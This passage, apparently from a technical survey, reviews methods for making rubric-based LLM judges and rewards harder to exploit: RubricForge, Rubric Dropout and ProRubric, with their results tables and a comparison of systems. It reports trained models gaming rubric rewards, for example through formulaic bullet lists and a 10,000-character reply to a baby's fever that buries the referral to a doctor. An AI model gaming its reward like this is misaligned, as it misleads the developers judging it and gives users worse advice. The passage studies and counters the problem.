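This is useful when checking the true outcome would be slow or harmful. For instance, a company testing whether an agent can issue refunds correctly would not want to issue real ones.

Quinn and colleagues tested the rubric on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and compared it with a judge that used a generic rubric. The test trajectories came from different tasks than those used to write the rubric. The false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many false passes.

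The two judges disagree on three trajectories, all failed runs that only the generic judge passed. If the new rubric were no better, all three disagreements would favor the same judge about one time in four. Quinn and colleagues accept that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant, but they present the reduction in false passes as their main result. Both results come from the same three trajectories, so they are equally uncertain.

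On WebShop, where runs can earn partial credit, the learned rubric ranked outcomes slightly better than the generic one, with a correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking compared with 0.37. But the generic judge's scores were slightly closer to the true scores.

Quinn and colleagues focus on false passes because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only requires another attempt. That is reasonable for a final check before release. But in a learning loop, a false fail can also remove a sound skill or train an agent away from correct work.

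The same 7-billion-parameter model served as agent and judge, and its weights were fixed, so the agent never learned from the rubric's verdicts. The experiment therefore does not show how well the rubric would work on an agent trained to satisfy it. A frozen rubric also cannot account for new kinds of failure until someone collects new labelled runs and repeats the process.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric at each step

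A rubric can become harder to exploit even if nobody rewrites its criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model may learn to satisfy this criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted list. If the rubric is fixed, training keeps rewarding the habit on every question that includes the criterion.

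Rubric Dropout leaves out a random share of the criteria, typically 30 or 50%, at each training step. The reward is then

weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets / total weight of the kept criteria.

The method keeps at least three criteria. Within each training step, it applies the same criteria to every answer to a given question, because training compares those answers with one another. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

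Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the bullet points satisfy one of them. Without dropout, they earn 0.1 of the reward every time. If dropout keeps five criteria at each step, the bullet points earn 0.2 in half of the steps and nothing in the rest, so their reward varies more but still averages 0.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this variation discourages the model from relying on a single criterion, but they describe this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

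Repeated criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria reward clear organisation and the method drops each with 50% probability, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also test a version that groups similar criteria and drops each group together. In their experiments, this version improved results further at the same dropout rate.

In one experiment, Qwen models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers on a different benchmark. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model and no dropout, the scores from both judges rose at first. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

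The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 and the best score the model trained without dropout reached at any point.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
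| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than the late average with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. A developer would need the stronger judge to know when to stop, which costs 20 times as much per unit of text. Dropout adds no judge calls and can be combined with early stopping.

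### Criteria that have to hold together

Most rubric rewards add up the points for separate criteria, so an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how this affects medical advice. A model trained on such a rubric answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in a long text.

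The paper proposes ProRubric, which groups the criteria into two to five dimensions based on the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a dimension's points only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria. Each dimension also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that loses the answer those points whatever else it contains. A model does the grouping once, before training.

Suppose a dimension has three equally important criteria, and the model independently meets the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. With an ordinary sum, raising the success rate on any criterion by one percentage point adds an average of about 0.33% of the dimension's points. ProRubric counts the improvement only when the other two criteria are also met. The same improvement then adds 0.18% (0.9 × 0.2) on an easy criterion and 0.81% (0.9 × 0.9) on the hard one, which is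 4.5 times as much.

With grouping, however, if no attempt at a question meets a whole dimension, every attempt scores zero on it, and a near miss counts the same as a complete failure in training.

Researchers can test a reward's incentives before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
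|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing without changing the meaning shifted each reward by about one point, so the ordinary sum barely detected the loss of the most important advice. ProRubric penalised that loss more, though it still gave a small reward for naming an item.

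After training the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on the usual detailed criteria, and appropriateness was its score on physician-written criteria that they had kept out of training.

| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with an ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

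ProRubric recovered about 38% of the lost appropriateness, so the trained model was still much worse than the untrained one on that measure. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length does not explain the loss. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, so this simpler change did about as well as ProRubric on appropriateness.

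Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal, with better rubric scores but worse answers, and suspected that their rubrics left too much out. The ProRubric results suggest that how a rubric combines its criteria also matters, although a high score on one dimension can still offset a low score on another in the final sum.

### When a stronger judge is the reference

The tests of Rubric Dropout and ProRubric both rely on a language model judge that took no part in training. This judge is harder for the trained model to exploit because training never rewarded the model for getting high scores from it, but the judge can still be wrong.

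Yang and colleagues therefore look at whether their two judges' scores move apart during training, not at the size of the gap. A judge that is always five points too strict lowers its whole curve by five points, but this cannot make the curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. A bias that depends on style could do so. If the stronger judge marks down bullet points and the model uses more of them during training, the judge's scores will fall even if the advice is just as good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot rule this out. They also examined the answers and the wrongly credited criteria, and found signs of formulaic shortcuts.

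*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared answers from before and after ordinary rubric training without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the answers from before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Whether a developer concluded that the science training had worked or had done harm would therefore depend on which judge they used.

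Physicians wrote the criteria for the appropriateness scores, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether the answers met them, so the scores are not a clinical assessment. Clinicians would have to grade a sample of the answers to show whether ProRubric gives better medical advice.

### What each system keeps fixed

The table compares these systems with RuHarness and CoEvoSkills. An outside check loses some of its independence when its results guide development, as happens with the hidden test in CoEvoSkills.

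| System | What may change in the criteria | Who or what changes it | What stays fixed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuHarness | The pool of criteria and their priorities | The model that also runs the agent | The benchmark's evaluator | Held-out tasks |
| CoEvoSkills | The verifier's own tests | A separate session of the skill writer's model | The hidden test | The hidden test, which also guides development |
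| Double Ratchet | The defect detectors and how they combine | The metric loop | The ten reference items | A held-out reference set and an independent judge |
| EvoSkill v2 | Nothing during a run | The user supplies the grader, and the adaptor sets the task list beforehand | The grader and the division of tasks | Held-out tasks that the evolver never sees |
| RubricForge | The rubric's wording, until the system freezes it | An optimiser that learns from labelled runs | The judging model and, after learning, the rubric | True outcomes of held-out runs |
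| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each training step | A random draw | The wording of the criteria | A stronger judge on another benchmark |
| ProRubric | How criteria combine, including the failure clauses, before training | A model that groups them | The dimensions during training | Physician-written criteria, applied by another model |
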